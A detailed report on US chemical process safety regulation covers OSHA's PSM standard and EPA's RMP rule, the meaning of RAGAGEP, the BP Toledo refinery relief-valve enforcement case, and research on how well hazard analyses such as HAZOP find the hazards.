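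Both sides had reasonable concerns. OSHA worried that an employer could write a weak internal standard, comply with it and claim to have met the rule. The 2015 memorandum closed that gap by making published codes the minimum. But a committee that writes "should" has usually decided against "shall", perhaps because the recommendation does not suit every plant. Under the 2015 policy, a company that ignored a recommendation had to be ready to prove that its own approach was just as good, which nearly made the recommendation compulsory. Compulsory recommendations would also have fit poorly with the rule's history, since OSHA had dropped its list of standards bodies in 1992 after companies objected to binding codes.

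The 2016 policy gives inspectors more work. To cite a company for departing from a "should" provision, they must make the case that its conduct falls short of good practice, which takes an engineer's judgement.

### When the code changes after the plant is built

Chemical plants last for decades, but committees revise the codes for their equipment every few years. Paragraph (d)(3)(iii) of the PSM standard therefore requires employers to determine and document that equipment built to codes, standards or practices "no longer in general use" is "designed, maintained, inspected, tested, and operating in a safe manner".

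Suppose the reactor's relief valve met the code when the company installed it in 1995. An accident elsewhere shows that valves of this kind can jam, and the committee adds a requirement for a different design. Under OSHA's 2016 memorandum, the consequences depend on what the committee wrote:

- If the new edition explicitly covers existing equipment, the change is relevant to whether the old valve still conforms to RAGAGEP.
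- If it does not, the company has no duty to replace the valve, but under paragraph (d)(3)(iii) it must still determine and document that the valve is safe.

The committee therefore decides whether its revision applies to existing plants, and its members may well include engineers from the companies that would have to pay for the changes. There are good reasons not to make every change retroactive, because rebuilding a working plant is expensive and creates its own risks. The duty to document that existing equipment is safe is meant to catch old designs that are dangerous.

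How much that duty requires is less clear. In 1992 OSHA declined to specify a method and gave three examples: showing that the equipment is consistent with the latest editions of the codes, performing an engineering analysis, or documenting that it has operated successfully in the past. EPA, whose RMP rule has an almost identical provision, is stricter about the last. In May 2025 guidance, it tells plants that not having had an accident so far is "an inappropriate evaluation" for choosing not to follow an updated practice, especially because committees often update their practices in response to accidents at other plants.

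EPA has the better argument, because a clean record over the life of a plant can rule out frequent accidents but is very weak evidence about rare ones. With its shared sensor, the imaginary reactor would burst about once in 4,700 years, so about 99.4 percent of such reactors would run for thirty years without bursting. If the risk were ten times higher, about 94 percent still would.

The phrase "no longer in general use" is also unclear. After a committee publishes a new edition, most existing plants still follow the old one for years, so a company could argue that the old edition remains in general use and that paragraph (d)(3)(iii) does not yet apply. OSHA dealt with this in its 2015 memorandum by expecting employers to address whatever an update revealed, for instance when they revalidated their hazard analyses. It dropped that expectation in the 2016 version.

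### EPA's gap analysis

EPA's March 2024 amendments added a similar expectation to the RMP rule by requiring hazard analysis teams in top-tier plants to address safety gaps between old codes and current ones. The requirement applies whether or not the old code is still in general use, and it follows the five-year revalidation cycle. The 2024 rule also requires companies to report to EPA any recommendation from this comparison that they decline.

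EPA postponed several parts of the 2024 rule until May 2027. *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a Mondaq article by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, does not list the gap analysis among the postponed provisions, so that requirement appears to have applied since the rule took effect in May 2024. Reports of declined recommendations are due by May 2028.

On 24 February 2026 EPA proposed to rescind both. Its reasons were largely ones that companies had raised against the requirement before 2024:

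- **Duplication.** The rule already requires plants to evaluate older equipment under its own version of paragraph (d)(3)(iii).
- **The wrong people.** A hazard analysis team studies what can go wrong in a process. Comparing editions of a code is a different job, and some companies have a separate team for it.
- **Mismatched wording.** The gap analysis refers to "codes, standards, or practices" where the rest of the rule refers to RAGAGEP, and OSHA's hazard analysis paragraph has nothing equivalent.
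- **No evidence of a benefit.** Commenters argued that EPA had shown no demonstrable gain in safety and had not counted the cost.

The case for keeping the requirement comes mostly from EPA's explanation of the 2024 rule. EPA said that plants already had a duty to evaluate updated codes, citing past enforcement cases as proof, and that the new paragraph only clarified when, at a minimum, they had to do it. The 2026 proposal cites the same cases to argue that the new wording was unnecessary because EPA could already enforce the duty under the old wording.

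In both 2024 and 2026, EPA held that plants must compare their equipment with current codes, but it changed its position on whether the hazard analysis paragraph should say so. In 2024 it left the requirement out of its cost estimate because it considered it a clarification. In 2026 it conceded that the requirement might have created extra work. Some of that work may have come from plants making the comparison for the first time, probably because they had misunderstood or ignored the old rule, in which case the clarification would have served its purpose. Some may have been duplication by companies that already compared codes elsewhere. EPA offers no figures showing which was more common.

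The objection about the team is partly right, because a HAZOP team that has spent a week on deviations is not the ideal group to read three editions of a piping code. But a specialist could make the comparison beforehand and give the team the results, much as someone compiles the process safety information before the study begins.

The main loss would be the five-year deadline. EPA would keep another 2024 addition, which requires top-tier plants to keep their process safety information "up to date". It explains that plants need not evaluate a new code the minute it appears, but that the duty is not simply tied to the five-year cycle of hazard analyses either. In its guidance, EPA expects plants to review new and updated practices "regularly". An inspector can easily show that a plant missed a five-year deadline, but would find it much harder to show that its reviews were not regular enough.

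In 2024 EPA thought that publicly reporting declined recommendations would help communities plan for emergencies and encourage companies to improve. In 2026 it argued that plants already keep this information in their hazard analyses, that a long list could alarm people who lacked the context, and that teams might avoid recording an idea as a "recommendation" if the company would have to justify the rejection to the government. Nobody has measured how often teams hold back in this way, but they have a clear incentive to do so.

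### Where the two rules stand

EPA's proposal does not appear to have become final by the start of December 2026, so the 2024 text remains in force. The comment period has closed, and in August the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). The OMB agenda entry for the proposal gives an estimated saving to companies of about $235 million to $240 million a year for the whole package, which also deals with audits, safer technology and public access to information. The entry does not show how much of that would come from dropping the gap analysis.

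Companies have some reason to wait before reorganising their hazard analyses. EPA amended the RMP rule in January 2017, repealed much of that amendment in 2019 and restored many of its provisions in 2024. The 2026 proposal is the fourth in ten years to modify the rule, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026).

OSHA's rule has hardly changed. In a letter of 5 May 2016, reproduced on a process safety website as SAFTENG's *OSHA PSM Letter* (2016), government lawyers told a federal appeals court that OSHA had begun consulting small businesses that day, which they called the first step in a comprehensive rulemaking to update the PSM standard. More than ten years later, OSHA has not proposed a revised rule. Its July 2026 agenda lists the project under "long-term actions", which means that the agency expects to take no regulatory action on it within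 twelve months, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026). One of EPA's main reasons for dropping the gap analysis is to bring its rule back into line with OSHA's, whose wording on hazard analysis dates from 1992.

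## What happened when inspectors enforced RAGAGEP?

In June 2007 OSHA began inspecting the country's oil refineries. Its inspectors cited them for failing to document compliance with RAGAGEP more often than for breaking any other provision of the PSM standard. One of those inspections, at a BP refinery in Ohio, led to the Review Commission's first ruling on the phrase, 26 years after the rule took effect. OSHA had proposed $2.87 million in penalties on the items that went to a hearing and ended up with $7,000.

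### The refinery programme

Before 2007 OSHA mostly enforced the standard after something had gone wrong. Accidents, complaints and referrals prompted 73 percent of its early process safety inspections, according to *OSHA's Refinery & Chemical National Emphasis Programs* (Marshall, 2012), a talk by the agency's process safety coordinator.

OSHA started its planned inspections with refineries because of their safety record. In the directive that set up the programme, *Petroleum Refinery Process Safety Management National Emphasis Program* (2007), the agency counted 36 fatal or catastrophic releases at refineries since May 1992, more than in the next three industries combined. The refinery releases killed 52 workers, 15 of them in an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005.

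OSHA planned to visit every refinery under federal jurisdiction within two years, according to *Preliminary Findings from Osha's Petroleum Refinery National Emphasis Program* (2009), a conference abstract. Inspectors worked from a fixed list of questions, which OSHA published with the program's directive, and from a second list that could change. Each inspection took about 1,000 hours, compared with 25 for an average OSHA inspection. The agency reissued the directive as OSHA's *Petroleum Refinery Process Safety Management National Emphasis Program* (2009) to give two regions more time, and inspectors finished the last refineries in 2011.

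Marshall reported an average of 11.2 citations and $76,821 in proposed penalties per inspection. Earlier process safety inspections had averaged 2.3 citations and $2,950. Inspectors who spend 1,000 hours in a plant with a list of questions will find more than inspectors who don't, so the increase doesn't show that refineries had become worse. OSHA's *Refinery NEP First Year Inspection Results* (2009) reported an even higher rate, with 348 process safety citations at 14 refineries, or about 25 each. The later average of 11.2 is probably lower partly because OSHA also inspected contractors working at the refineries.

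Inspectors issued 71 citations under the paragraph on documenting compliance with RAGAGEP. That was 7.0 percent of the process safety citations, according to *OSHA's Refinery & Chemical National Emphasis Programs* (Barab, 2012), a talk by OSHA's deputy head with the same title as Marshall's. The share of citations that involved RAGAGEP was larger, because RAGAGEP also helps determine which equipment is deficient, and inspectors issued another 63 citations for failing to correct deficiencies. The two groups together make up about 13 percent of the total, but that overstates the share, since some deficiencies, such as broken bolts, can be recognised without a code.

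Many RAGAGEP citations described faults that few engineers would defend. OSHA paraphrased the early ones in *Attachment B Citation Summaries*. One employer had set the relief devices on a heat exchanger to open at 540 and 600 pounds per square inch (psi), although its maximum working pressure was 480 psi. At another site, workers had to open stuck valves with hydraulic jacks and a sledgehammer. A published code is a good standard for judging such cases because the plant departs from it so far. The BP case, by contrast, involved a limit that careful engineers sometimes exceeded on purpose.

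### The case against BP

The refinery, in the Toledo suburb of Oregon, Ohio, dates from 1919. BP bought it in 1991 and was running it for a joint venture, BP-Husky, when OSHA inspected it from 10 September to 18 December 2009. In March 2010 OSHA issued three citations with proposed penalties of $3,042,000.

BP settled two of them before the hearing, accepting nine serious violations at $5,000 each. The remaining citation alleged "willful" violations, meaning the employer had knowingly disregarded the law or been plainly indifferent to safety. OSHA proposed $70,000 for each of the citation's 41 numbered items, or $2.87 million in total. Many items had two parts, and the Commission counted 65 in all.

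The file published by OSHRC (the Review Commission) contains the 2013 decision of an administrative law judge, Sharon Calhoun, and the Commission's decision of 27 September 2018. Calhoun heard 19 days of evidence and upheld five items, with a penalty of $7,000 each. The Commission reviewed 56 items, threw out the five she had upheld, and upheld two she had thrown out.

| Subject | Judge, 2013 | Commission, 2018 |
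|---|---|---|
| Eleven relief valves with too much inlet pressure drop | For BP | For BP, with one member dissenting on five valves |
| Five relief valves that were too small or had too much back pressure | For OSHA in part, $35,000 | For BP |
| One undersized relief valve on a drum out of service | For BP | For BP |
| Nine heat exchangers said to lack relief devices | For BP | For BP |
| Connections between the fire-fighting water and other water systems | For BP | For OSHA, $7,000 |
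| Nine buildings exposed to a possible blast | For BP | For BP |

Much of OSHA's evidence came from BP. In 2008 the company hired a consultancy, Middough, to check all 1,800 of the refinery's relief valves, at an engineering cost of more than $6 million. OSHA asked for the draft reports and took the pressure drops from them without checking the figures itself.

BP objected that OSHA's policy discourages inspectors from using voluntary safety audits to find violations. Calhoun agreed that OSHA had broken the policy, though she did not decide the case on that ground. The Commission held that the reports were not voluntary audits, because BP had commissioned them to update the safety information that the PSM standard requires. That was probably right, but it gives employers a reason to commission less thorough studies, since a more thorough study gives an inspector more to cite.

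### How a relief valve chatters

Suppose a relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel reaches 200 psi, its set pressure, and closes again at 188 psi. Engineers call the 12 psi difference the blowdown.

A pipe connects the valve to the vessel. While the valve is shut, nothing flows through the pipe, so the pressure is the same at both ends. Once the valve opens, the escaping gas loses pressure to friction in the pipe. Engineers call this loss the inlet pressure drop.

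Suppose friction lowers the pressure at the valve by 10 psi during flow. The valve opens at 200 psi, and the pressure at the valve immediately falls to 190 psi, although the vessel is still at 200. The valve stays open because it closes at 188 psi. It reaches that pressure when the vessel has fallen to 198 psi. Once the valve closes, the flow stops and there is no more friction, so the pressure at the valve rises to 198 psi, which is too low to reopen it.

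Now suppose the pipe is longer or narrower and the drop is 15 psi. The valve opens at 200 psi, the pressure at the valve falls to 185, and the valve closes at once. With no flow, the pressure returns to 200 and the valve opens again. This rapid opening and closing is called chatter. It can wreck the valve when the other protections have already failed, and release hot fuel into the plant. In this simple model, a valve chatters when the drop is at least as large as the blowdown.

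The usual limit on the inlet pressure drop is 3 percent of the set pressure. When the inspection began, BP's policy for existing valves allowed more: the lower of the blowdown or 7 percent of the set pressure. BP changed the 7 percent to 5 percent in October 2009, while the inspectors were still there. Its outside expert, Georges Melhem, had recommended keeping the drop below the blowdown by a margin of 2 percent of the set pressure. The example valve does differently under each rule:

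| Rule | Largest drop allowed | A drop of 10 psi |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent of set pressure | 6 psi | Fails |
| BP's first policy: the lower of the blowdown (12 psi) or 7 percent (14 psi) | 12 psi | Passes |
| BP's revised policy: the lower of the blowdown (12 psi) or 5 percent (10 psi) | 10 psi | Just passes |
| Blowdown minus 2 percent of set pressure | 8 psi | Fails |

The industry assumed at the time that manufacturers shipped these valves with a 7 percent blowdown. BP's first policy therefore allowed the pressure drop to reach the point where chatter could begin, leaving no margin for a sticky valve or a calculation error.

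### Was 3 percent the only good practice?

OSHA cited eleven valves with calculated drops of 3.2 to 8.8 percent, though Middough later recalculated two of them at below 3 percent. OSHA argued that 3 percent was the only recognised and generally accepted limit for any American refinery, pointing to valve manufacturers' manuals, documents from API and ASME, and Ohio law.

Its expert witness Cassandra Hamlin had managed a study of relief valves for API, in which seven refineries reported 45 leaks caused by unstable valves. She compared the 3 percent limit to the commandments Moses brought down from Mount Sinai. She also described research by the electricity industry, which had spent $30 million looking for a formula to predict chatter, concluded that there were too many variables, and decided to test each valve in place instead. Hamlin argued that if nobody can predict which valves will chatter,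 a company should install only what it has good reason to think will work, and that 3 percent was the only rule available.

This was OSHA's best argument, but the unpredictability of chatter also weakens the case for the 3 percent rule. A 1998 guideline from the Center for Chemical Process Safety reported that some pipe layouts caused chatter at losses below 3 percent, while others did not at losses above it. The guideline called the rule oversimplified but still recommended it as accepted practice because there was no agreed replacement.

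BP relied on the wording of API's Recommended Practice 520, the main American guide to installing relief valves in refineries. API had set the 3 percent limit in 1963, but in 1994 it changed "shall" to "should" and added that an "engineering analysis of the valve performance at higher inlet losses" might permit a larger pressure drop. Under BP's policy, comparing the pressure drop with the blowdown counted as this analysis because, BP said, experience showed that a valve would stay open if the pressure did not fall below the closing point.

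OSHA replied that no refinery could use this exception, because API had never explained how to do the analysis. An API working group had tried to agree on a method and failed.

Calhoun rejected OSHA's case on broad grounds, holding that the agency was turning a performance standard into a fixed numerical rule and that employers could also rely on appropriate internal standards. OSHA's lawyers had quoted a sentence from the 1992 preamble to show that RAGAGEP included published codes, but had left out the part that also included internal standards.

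The Commission's reasons were narrower. Because the PSM standard is a performance standard, the two-member majority held that the most relevant source of RAGAGEP was "the one on which the employer relied", which was API 520. The majority found that the exception in API 520 did not require any agreed method. It reasoned that API would have had no reason to adopt the exception in 1994 and reaffirm it in 2003 and 2011 if, as OSHA argued, nobody could use it. It concluded that the 3 percent limit was an accepted practice but not necessarily the only one for existing valves.

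The words "should" and "may" in API 520 therefore decided the issue. If API had kept "shall" in 1994 and added no exception, BP would have had to defend its 7 percent figure as an internal standard that conflicted with the industry's main document.

### What the Commission declined to decide

The majority did not rule on whether BP's own limits were good practice, but it wrote in a footnote that the evidence tended to show that a limit above 5 percent could not have been good practice in 2009. Five of the valves were above 5 percent, both when OSHA cited them and after recalculation, but BP still won on them.

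The reason was fair notice. The law requires a citation to "describe with particularity the nature of the violation", so that the employer knows what it has to answer. OSHA's citation alleged that each valve had a pressure drop "greater than 3%", and its lawyers argued from the opening statement to the last brief that no other limit was acceptable. The majority thought BP might have brought different evidence had it known that 5 or 7 percent was also in dispute. OSHA never asked to amend the citation, even after Calhoun ruled in 2013 that it was limited to the 3 percent theory.

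Commissioner Cynthia Attwood dissented on the five valves. She agreed that 3 percent was not the only accepted practice, but she thought the issue under the citation was whether the valves complied with RAGAGEP at all. The citation used that term, and BP had argued at length that its own limits complied. She also rejected Calhoun's view that OSHA was rewriting the standard. A performance standard leaves room for several good practices, but there may not be several for every detail of every machine.

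The evidence against the 7 percent limit came largely from BP's side. Melhem, who later testified for the company, had advised its Texas City refinery in December 2008 to lower the limit to 5 percent. Steve Cloutier, one of BP's specialists in relief systems, wanted the same. Another, Ed Zamejc, thought the physics justified a limit as high as the blowdown. A company committee first kept the 7 percent limit, then lowered it in September 2009, after Zamejc had retired. Cloutier testified that he supported 5 percent over 3 because correcting the small excess over 3 percent would mean shutting down and restarting a unit, which is itself dangerous.

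Attwood accepted the 5 percent limit on that evidence and held that OSHA had not shown it to be bad practice. BP had assessed the risk of the five valves above the limit and decided to wait until the next planned shutdown to repair them. Attwood did not think that assessing a risk counted as a measure to assure safe operation, because it did not reduce the risk. None of the five had been repaired by the hearing in June 2012.

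Attwood was more persuasive about the valves, though the majority had a fair point about the citation, since an employer should know before the hearing which number it has to defend. But BP had defended its own limits in detail, so it is hard to see what evidence it held back.

### Faults that BP admitted

BP agreed that five other valves fell short of RAGAGEP. Two were slightly too small; one had an opening of 0.110 square inches but needed 0.119. Three had too much back pressure, the pressure on the outlet side that pushes a valve shut. RAGAGEP generally limits this to 10 percent of the set pressure for valves of that type, but Middough had calculated back pressures above 40 and 50 percent.

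BP had kept the equipment running, with precautions, while it arranged repairs, as the mechanical integrity element allows. For the undersized valves, for example, it locked open the valves between neighbouring vessels so that excess pressure had another way out. OSHA did not dispute before the Commission that the precautions were good enough, but it argued that BP had still broken the separate duty to document that its equipment complied with RAGAGEP, and Calhoun agreed.

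All three commissioners disagreed with OSHA's reading, under which a company that found a fault could avoid a violation only by fixing it immediately or shutting down. OSHA had added the option of interim precautions in 1992 to prevent that. The Commission held that an employer who uses this option properly does not have to document compliance until the repair is done.

The Commission also held that the duty to document compliance with RAGAGEP applies every five years, not continuously, because the employer has to compile process safety information on the same schedule as its hazard analyses. A valve that falls out of compliance in the second year does not by itself put the employer in breach of that duty. The employer's inspections and tests, which follow their own schedule, have to catch the problem.

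That reading protects companies that find their own faults. It also makes the documentation paragraph, which inspectors cited most often, less useful for equipment that deteriorates between analyses. OSHA can still cite an employer for failing to inspect, or for leaving a known fault uncorrected without proper precautions.

### Proving a code's exceptions

OSHA also alleged that nine heat exchangers lacked required pressure relief devices. A heat exchanger passes one fluid through tubes inside a shell full of another, and OSHA argued that ASME's code required a device mounted on both the tube side and the shell side.

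The code allows a device to be away from the vessel in two situations, one of which is when no stop valve lies between them. OSHA presented no evidence that neither exception applied. Another vessel's relief valve protected seven of the nine exchangers, but the testimony did not make clear whether it protected both sides of each exchanger. The Commission found that OSHA had failed to prove a departure from the code. When an inspector relies on a code, OSHA therefore has to prove both that the main rule applies and that the exceptions don't.

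OSHA had also cited BP for failing to *document* that the exchangers complied, but it tried to prove only that the equipment was wrong and offered no evidence about BP's documents. The Commission rejected the citation for lack of that evidence. This casts some doubt on OSHA's later instruction that inspectors may cite employers under the documentation paragraph when the equipment itself does not comply. The doubt is limited because OSHA had not proved that the exchangers were non-compliant either.

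The items on the nine buildings failed for a reason that had little to do with RAGAGEP. BP's own reports from 1994 and 1995 had assessed the danger of an explosion and recommended that the company "consider" reducing the risk. OSHA cited BP for not resolving the recommendations, but the Commission found that BP had considered them. BP had put film on the windows, secured the lighting and begun a new laboratory. The Commission pointed out that OSHA could have cited other paragraphs if it thought the recommendations themselves were too weak. The word "consider" helped BP much as "should" in API 520 had.

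### The two violations that stood

The refinery's original builders used one water system for everything, including firefighting, as was usual in 1919. By 2009 a new refinery would have had a separate firewater system, so that other uses could not drain it and oil could not get into it. BP had begun separating its systems in the 1980s, but some connections remained.

OSHA cited BP under the paragraph on equipment built to practices "no longer in general use", and also for leaving the connections out of its hazard analyses. Calhoun had ruled for BP because BP's witnesses testified to no credible risk of contaminating the fire water.

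The Commission reversed her on both. It held that the paragraph on old equipment presumes a hazard, so OSHA did not have to prove one. BP's own expert testified that nobody starting from scratch would design the system that way, and the Commission took this as proof that the old practice was no longer in general use. BP's own audit, months before the inspection, had called for a hazard analysis of the connections, but BP produced no document showing that it had done one.

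The Commission treated the violations as serious rather than willful because BP had been removing the connections and had set a date for dealing with the rest. It grouped the two violations and imposed the maximum penalty for one serious violation, $7,000.

To win, OSHA had to show only that the design was old and that the required assessment was missing, not that BP had chosen the wrong engineering practice. The ruling makes the phrase "no longer in general use" easier to apply, at least where a company's expert is willing to describe how engineers would build the equipment today.

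### Did the yardstick fail?

Commentators drew different lessons from the decision. EHS Today's *Petroleum Refineries* described RAGAGEP as vaguely worded and said this gave companies "a ready defense". It also quotes Christopher Bacon, a lawyer for BP in the case, who thought the system had worked. He said several good practices can coexist, if a company can show it chose its own through a deliberate process. He expected the decision to help employers with strong safety programmes, but not those who had failed to write down their information or analyse their hazards.

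Bacon's client stood to benefit from that reading, but the valve evidence partly supports it. The engineers who studied existing valves most closely, including some at BP, settled on 5 percent. A regulation that fixed the limit at 3 percent would have forced repairs that Cloutier considered more dangerous than the fault. The open-ended wording also allowed practice to change without a new rule. API published a new edition of its document in 2015, and the Commission stressed that good practice in 2009 might no longer be good practice in 2018.

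OSHA's tactics explain much of the loss on the valves. It could have cited the 3 percent limit and argued in the alternative that the valves exceeded BP's own limit. Calhoun noted that three of them exceeded even the 7 percent limit, based on the figures in the citation. The 2016 memorandum advises citing RAGAGEP "such as" a named code, which should help inspectors avoid basing a case on a single number.

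Even so, the wording of the standard made enforcement difficult. OSHA has to prove that the employer's practice falls outside everything engineers generally accept as good, and it has to issue the citation within six months. BP's own limit changed during the inspection. The case took eight and a half years, and the Commission never ruled on whether 7 percent was acceptable. If the standard had set a fixed limit, OSHA could have settled the matter by comparing Middough's figures with it.

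OSHA did better when a dispute depended on the text of the rule. In *Secretary of Labor v. Wynnewood Refining Co., LLC* (2019), OSHRC upheld twelve process safety violations and $58,000 in penalties against an Oklahoma refinery. Eleven of the violations concerned a boiler that exploded during start-up in 2012 and killed two workers. The company argued that the PSM standard did not cover the boiler. The same three commissioners unanimously held that it did, because pipes connected the boiler to units full of flammable material. They relied on the standard's definition of a "process" and a dictionary definition of "interconnect", and did not have to decide what good engineering practice required.

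## Do hazard analyses find the hazards, and have accidents fallen?

The court cases dealt with what employers had to document and what OSHA had to prove, not with whether hazard analyses find the hazards. Few researchers have tested that question. The existing studies suggest that a competent analysis identifies most of the serious accidents that could happen at a plant but misses a substantial minority, especially those that begin with human error or poor management. Reported chemical accidents in the United States fell between 2014 and 2023, but nobody has shown how much of the decline the rules caused.

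### Checking analyses against real accidents

One way to test a hazard analysis is to check whether it would have predicted accidents that happened. Suokas (1985) did this in a Finnish dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, for HAZOP and for work safety analysis, a method for finding the hazards in a worker's tasks. He also had analysts study the same object separately, and he compared each method's findings with those of other methods. The analyses yielded a lot of useful information but had obvious gaps, many of which Suokas attributed to the way both methods search. Guide words prompt people to think but don't work through every possibility as an algorithm would, so two teams can follow the same procedure and look in different places.

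Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, estimated what four methods miss: HAZOP, FMEA, a technique for analysing operators' mistakes, and a method for examining management failures. They collected 51 incident descriptions from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from an accident databank, and judged which of the contributing factors each method would have identified in a plant-wide analysis.

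| Type of contributing factor | Share the methods would have found |
|---|---|
| Physical | 66 percent |
| Human | 49 percent |
| Management and information | 33 percent |
| All | 55 percent |

The hardest factors to identify were maintenance errors, design errors, and operators misjudging what state the process was in.

These figures are judgements, since nobody performed the analyses. The researchers already knew how each accident had happened, which probably made the methods look better than they are. But the plants had presumably dealt with some of the easily found hazards before the study began, so the remaining incidents may have been unusually hard to foresee. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so 55 percent is only a rough guide.

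In *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries*, Duguid (2008), a consultant, classified about 1,000 major incidents from the 1940s to 2005 by cause. Missing or inadequate HAZOPs featured in 60 percent of the incidents before 1970, 40 percent of those in the 1970s, and 27 percent of those from 2000 to 2005. The share fell from 40 to 15 percent in the petroleum industry after the 1970s, but only from 45 to 43 percent in the chemical industry. Duguid concluded that HAZOP can be very effective and that the chemical industry had a lot of catching up to do.

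The petroleum figures are encouraging, but they don't show whether incidents became less frequent. As more plants adopt HAZOP, fewer incidents will involve a missing one, even if the number of incidents stays the same. HAZOP also did not exist for most of the period before 1970, so the 60 percent must rest on Duguid's opinion that a HAZOP would have helped. Runaway reactions are a plausible explanation for the chemical industry's poor result. They rose from 32 percent of its major incidents before 1990 to 47 percent afterwards, and a team can't foresee them unless somebody knows how the reaction behaves.

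### Giving several teams the same plant

Accident records cannot show how much a hazard analysis depends on who does it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this between 1988 and 1990 by having 11 teams analyse the same installation. According to *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000), the final results differed very widely, but the exercise was not detailed enough to explain why.

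A second exercise, the ASSURANCE project, ran from 1998 to 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams from regulators, consultancies, research institutes and a university analysed a real ammonia store that supplied a fertiliser factory. The store had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and places to unload ships and trucks. The teams visited the site once, received the same documents and agreed on common assumptions. Each then used its own methods, including HAZOP, structured what-if reviews, checklists and diagrams similar to fault trees.

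The teams' lists of scenarios differed substantially in detail, but all seven teams identified the most important hazardous events. This is probably the best evidence that trained analysts, whatever their method, will find the main dangers of a plant. Lauridsen and colleagues warn in a footnote that the agreement would be misleading if applied to accident prevention, because the techniques differ greatly in how well they identify hazards and preventive measures. Analysts are unlikely to overlook the possibility that a 15,000-tonne ammonia tank might burst, but preventing a burst requires knowing what could cause it, and the teams agreed less about causes. The project also left out detailed analysis of human and managerial factors, where Suokas and Pyy had found the methods weakest.

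The teams then estimated how often each of eleven agreed accidents would happen. Some of the results were these:

| Accident | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | Once in 6.7 million years | Once in 480 years | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | Once in 670 million years | Once in 210,000 years | 3,100 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | Once in 77,000 years | Once in 125 years | 615 |
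| Refrigerated tank ruptures | Once in 100 million years | Once in 1 million years | 100 |
| 10-inch refrigerated pipe ruptures | Once in 1.25 million years | Once in 220,000 years | 6 |

Suppose a company would tolerate an accident like the one with the truck's unloading arm once in 100,000 years, the limit used for the reactor in the LOPA example. The lowest estimate of the accident's frequency would be 1/67 of that limit and the highest would be 210 times the limit, so one team would tell the company to do nothing and another would tell it to rebuild the unloading station.

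Much of the spread came from ordinary choices, such as which database of failure rates to use or which numbers to take from it. Some teams counted valves and flanges as part of a pipe, while others ignored them. For a leak from the feed pipeline, one team considered 10 metres of pipe and another considered 1,000. Estimates of the harm also varied. If a ship's tank ruptured, the ammonia cloud would thin to 6,200 parts per million at 65 metres by one calculation and at 10 kilometres by another. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty, and want analysts to record their assumptions so that regulators can check them.

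Mobil's research company had told OSHA that such calculations rest on subjective assumptions, and these results support that view. The results also suggest that analysts underestimate their uncertainty. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier exercise on system reliability in which each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between the teams' results.

The calculations were better at ranking accidents. The six teams that estimated probabilities largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely, and all six ranked the rupture of a truck's tank last. The seventh team instead counted the independent failures needed for each accident. It ranked the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the ship's unloading arm among the least likely, although four of the other teams had ranked the arm first. Counting barriers ignores how good each one is. A HAZOP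 team can easily make the same mistake if it sees three entries in the safeguards column and doesn't check how good they are.

### How much do two teams miss?

At several sites, Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs, had two equally expert teams study the same unit. Their findings overlapped by 80 percent, and each team missed 5 percent of the major scenarios that the other found. If the teams' omissions were independent, both would miss about 0.25 percent of major scenarios (0.05 × 0.05). Independence, also assumed in Crawley's model, is optimistic because equivalent teams are likely to miss the same things. The consultancy does not report the number of sites or scenarios, and it has an interest in the result.

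It blames most missed scenarios on studies that cover only steady running. Teams often leave out start-up, shutdown and on-line maintenance, and the consultancy has found this gap in more than 80 percent of the thousands of HAZOPs it has audited. It says 70 to 80 percent of major accidents happen during such non-routine operation. Duguid's database gives a lower figure, 45 percent, but plants spend far less of their time than that starting up or shutting down, so these periods are still unusually dangerous.

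Companies also differ in what they mean by a HAZOP. In *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, written for HSE, Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten companies that operated offshore platforms. A large majority had modified the Chemical Industries Association's guide. Some recorded only the problems that needed action, and others made an entry for every guide word. Rushton and colleagues concluded that incomplete records substantially undermined any attempt to check the quality of a study. An inspector reading an incomplete record can't tell whether the team dismissed a hazard or never considered it.

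### Three accidents that the analyses did not prevent

The US Chemical Safety Board's reports on refinery accidents show how particular hazard analyses fell short. They cannot show how often this happens, because the Board does not investigate accidents that an analysis prevented.

In 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower. A faulty instrument showed the liquid level falling while it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. The relief valves opened into an old-fashioned vent stack, which threw flammable liquid into the air. The explosion killed 15 people, all in or near temporary office trailers beside the unit. The Chemical Safety Board found that the unit's hazard analyses had not properly considered the consequences of overfilling the tower. "More level" is an obvious deviation, but the team also had to consider a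 start-up and operators who believed a wrong reading. Suokas and Pyy had listed the misjudged state of a process among the hardest factors to identify.

Good practice was also an issue in the history of the vent stack. In 1992 OSHA cited the refinery, then owned by Amoco, over a similar stack that did not lead to a flare, which would have burned off the escaping material. OSHA dropped the citation in a settlement, and the refinery kept using such stacks.

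In 2010 a heat exchanger burst at Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, and killed seven workers. Hot hydrogen had seeped into the steel over many years and cracked it. The Board criticised the refinery's hazard analyses for relying on vague safeguards that nobody had checked. The published guidance was also at fault. API publishes curves showing the temperatures and hydrogen pressures that each type of steel can withstand. The part that failed had probably operated on the safe side of its curve, so a team that compared the exchanger with the industry's accepted practice would probably have found no problem.

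In 2012, a corroded pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. Nineteen workers were caught in the vapour cloud but escaped, and about 15,000 people nearby sought medical treatment for the effects of the smoke. Sulphur compounds in the hot oil had thinned the pipe, and the US Chemical Safety Board found that the hazard analysis had not examined this kind of corrosion.

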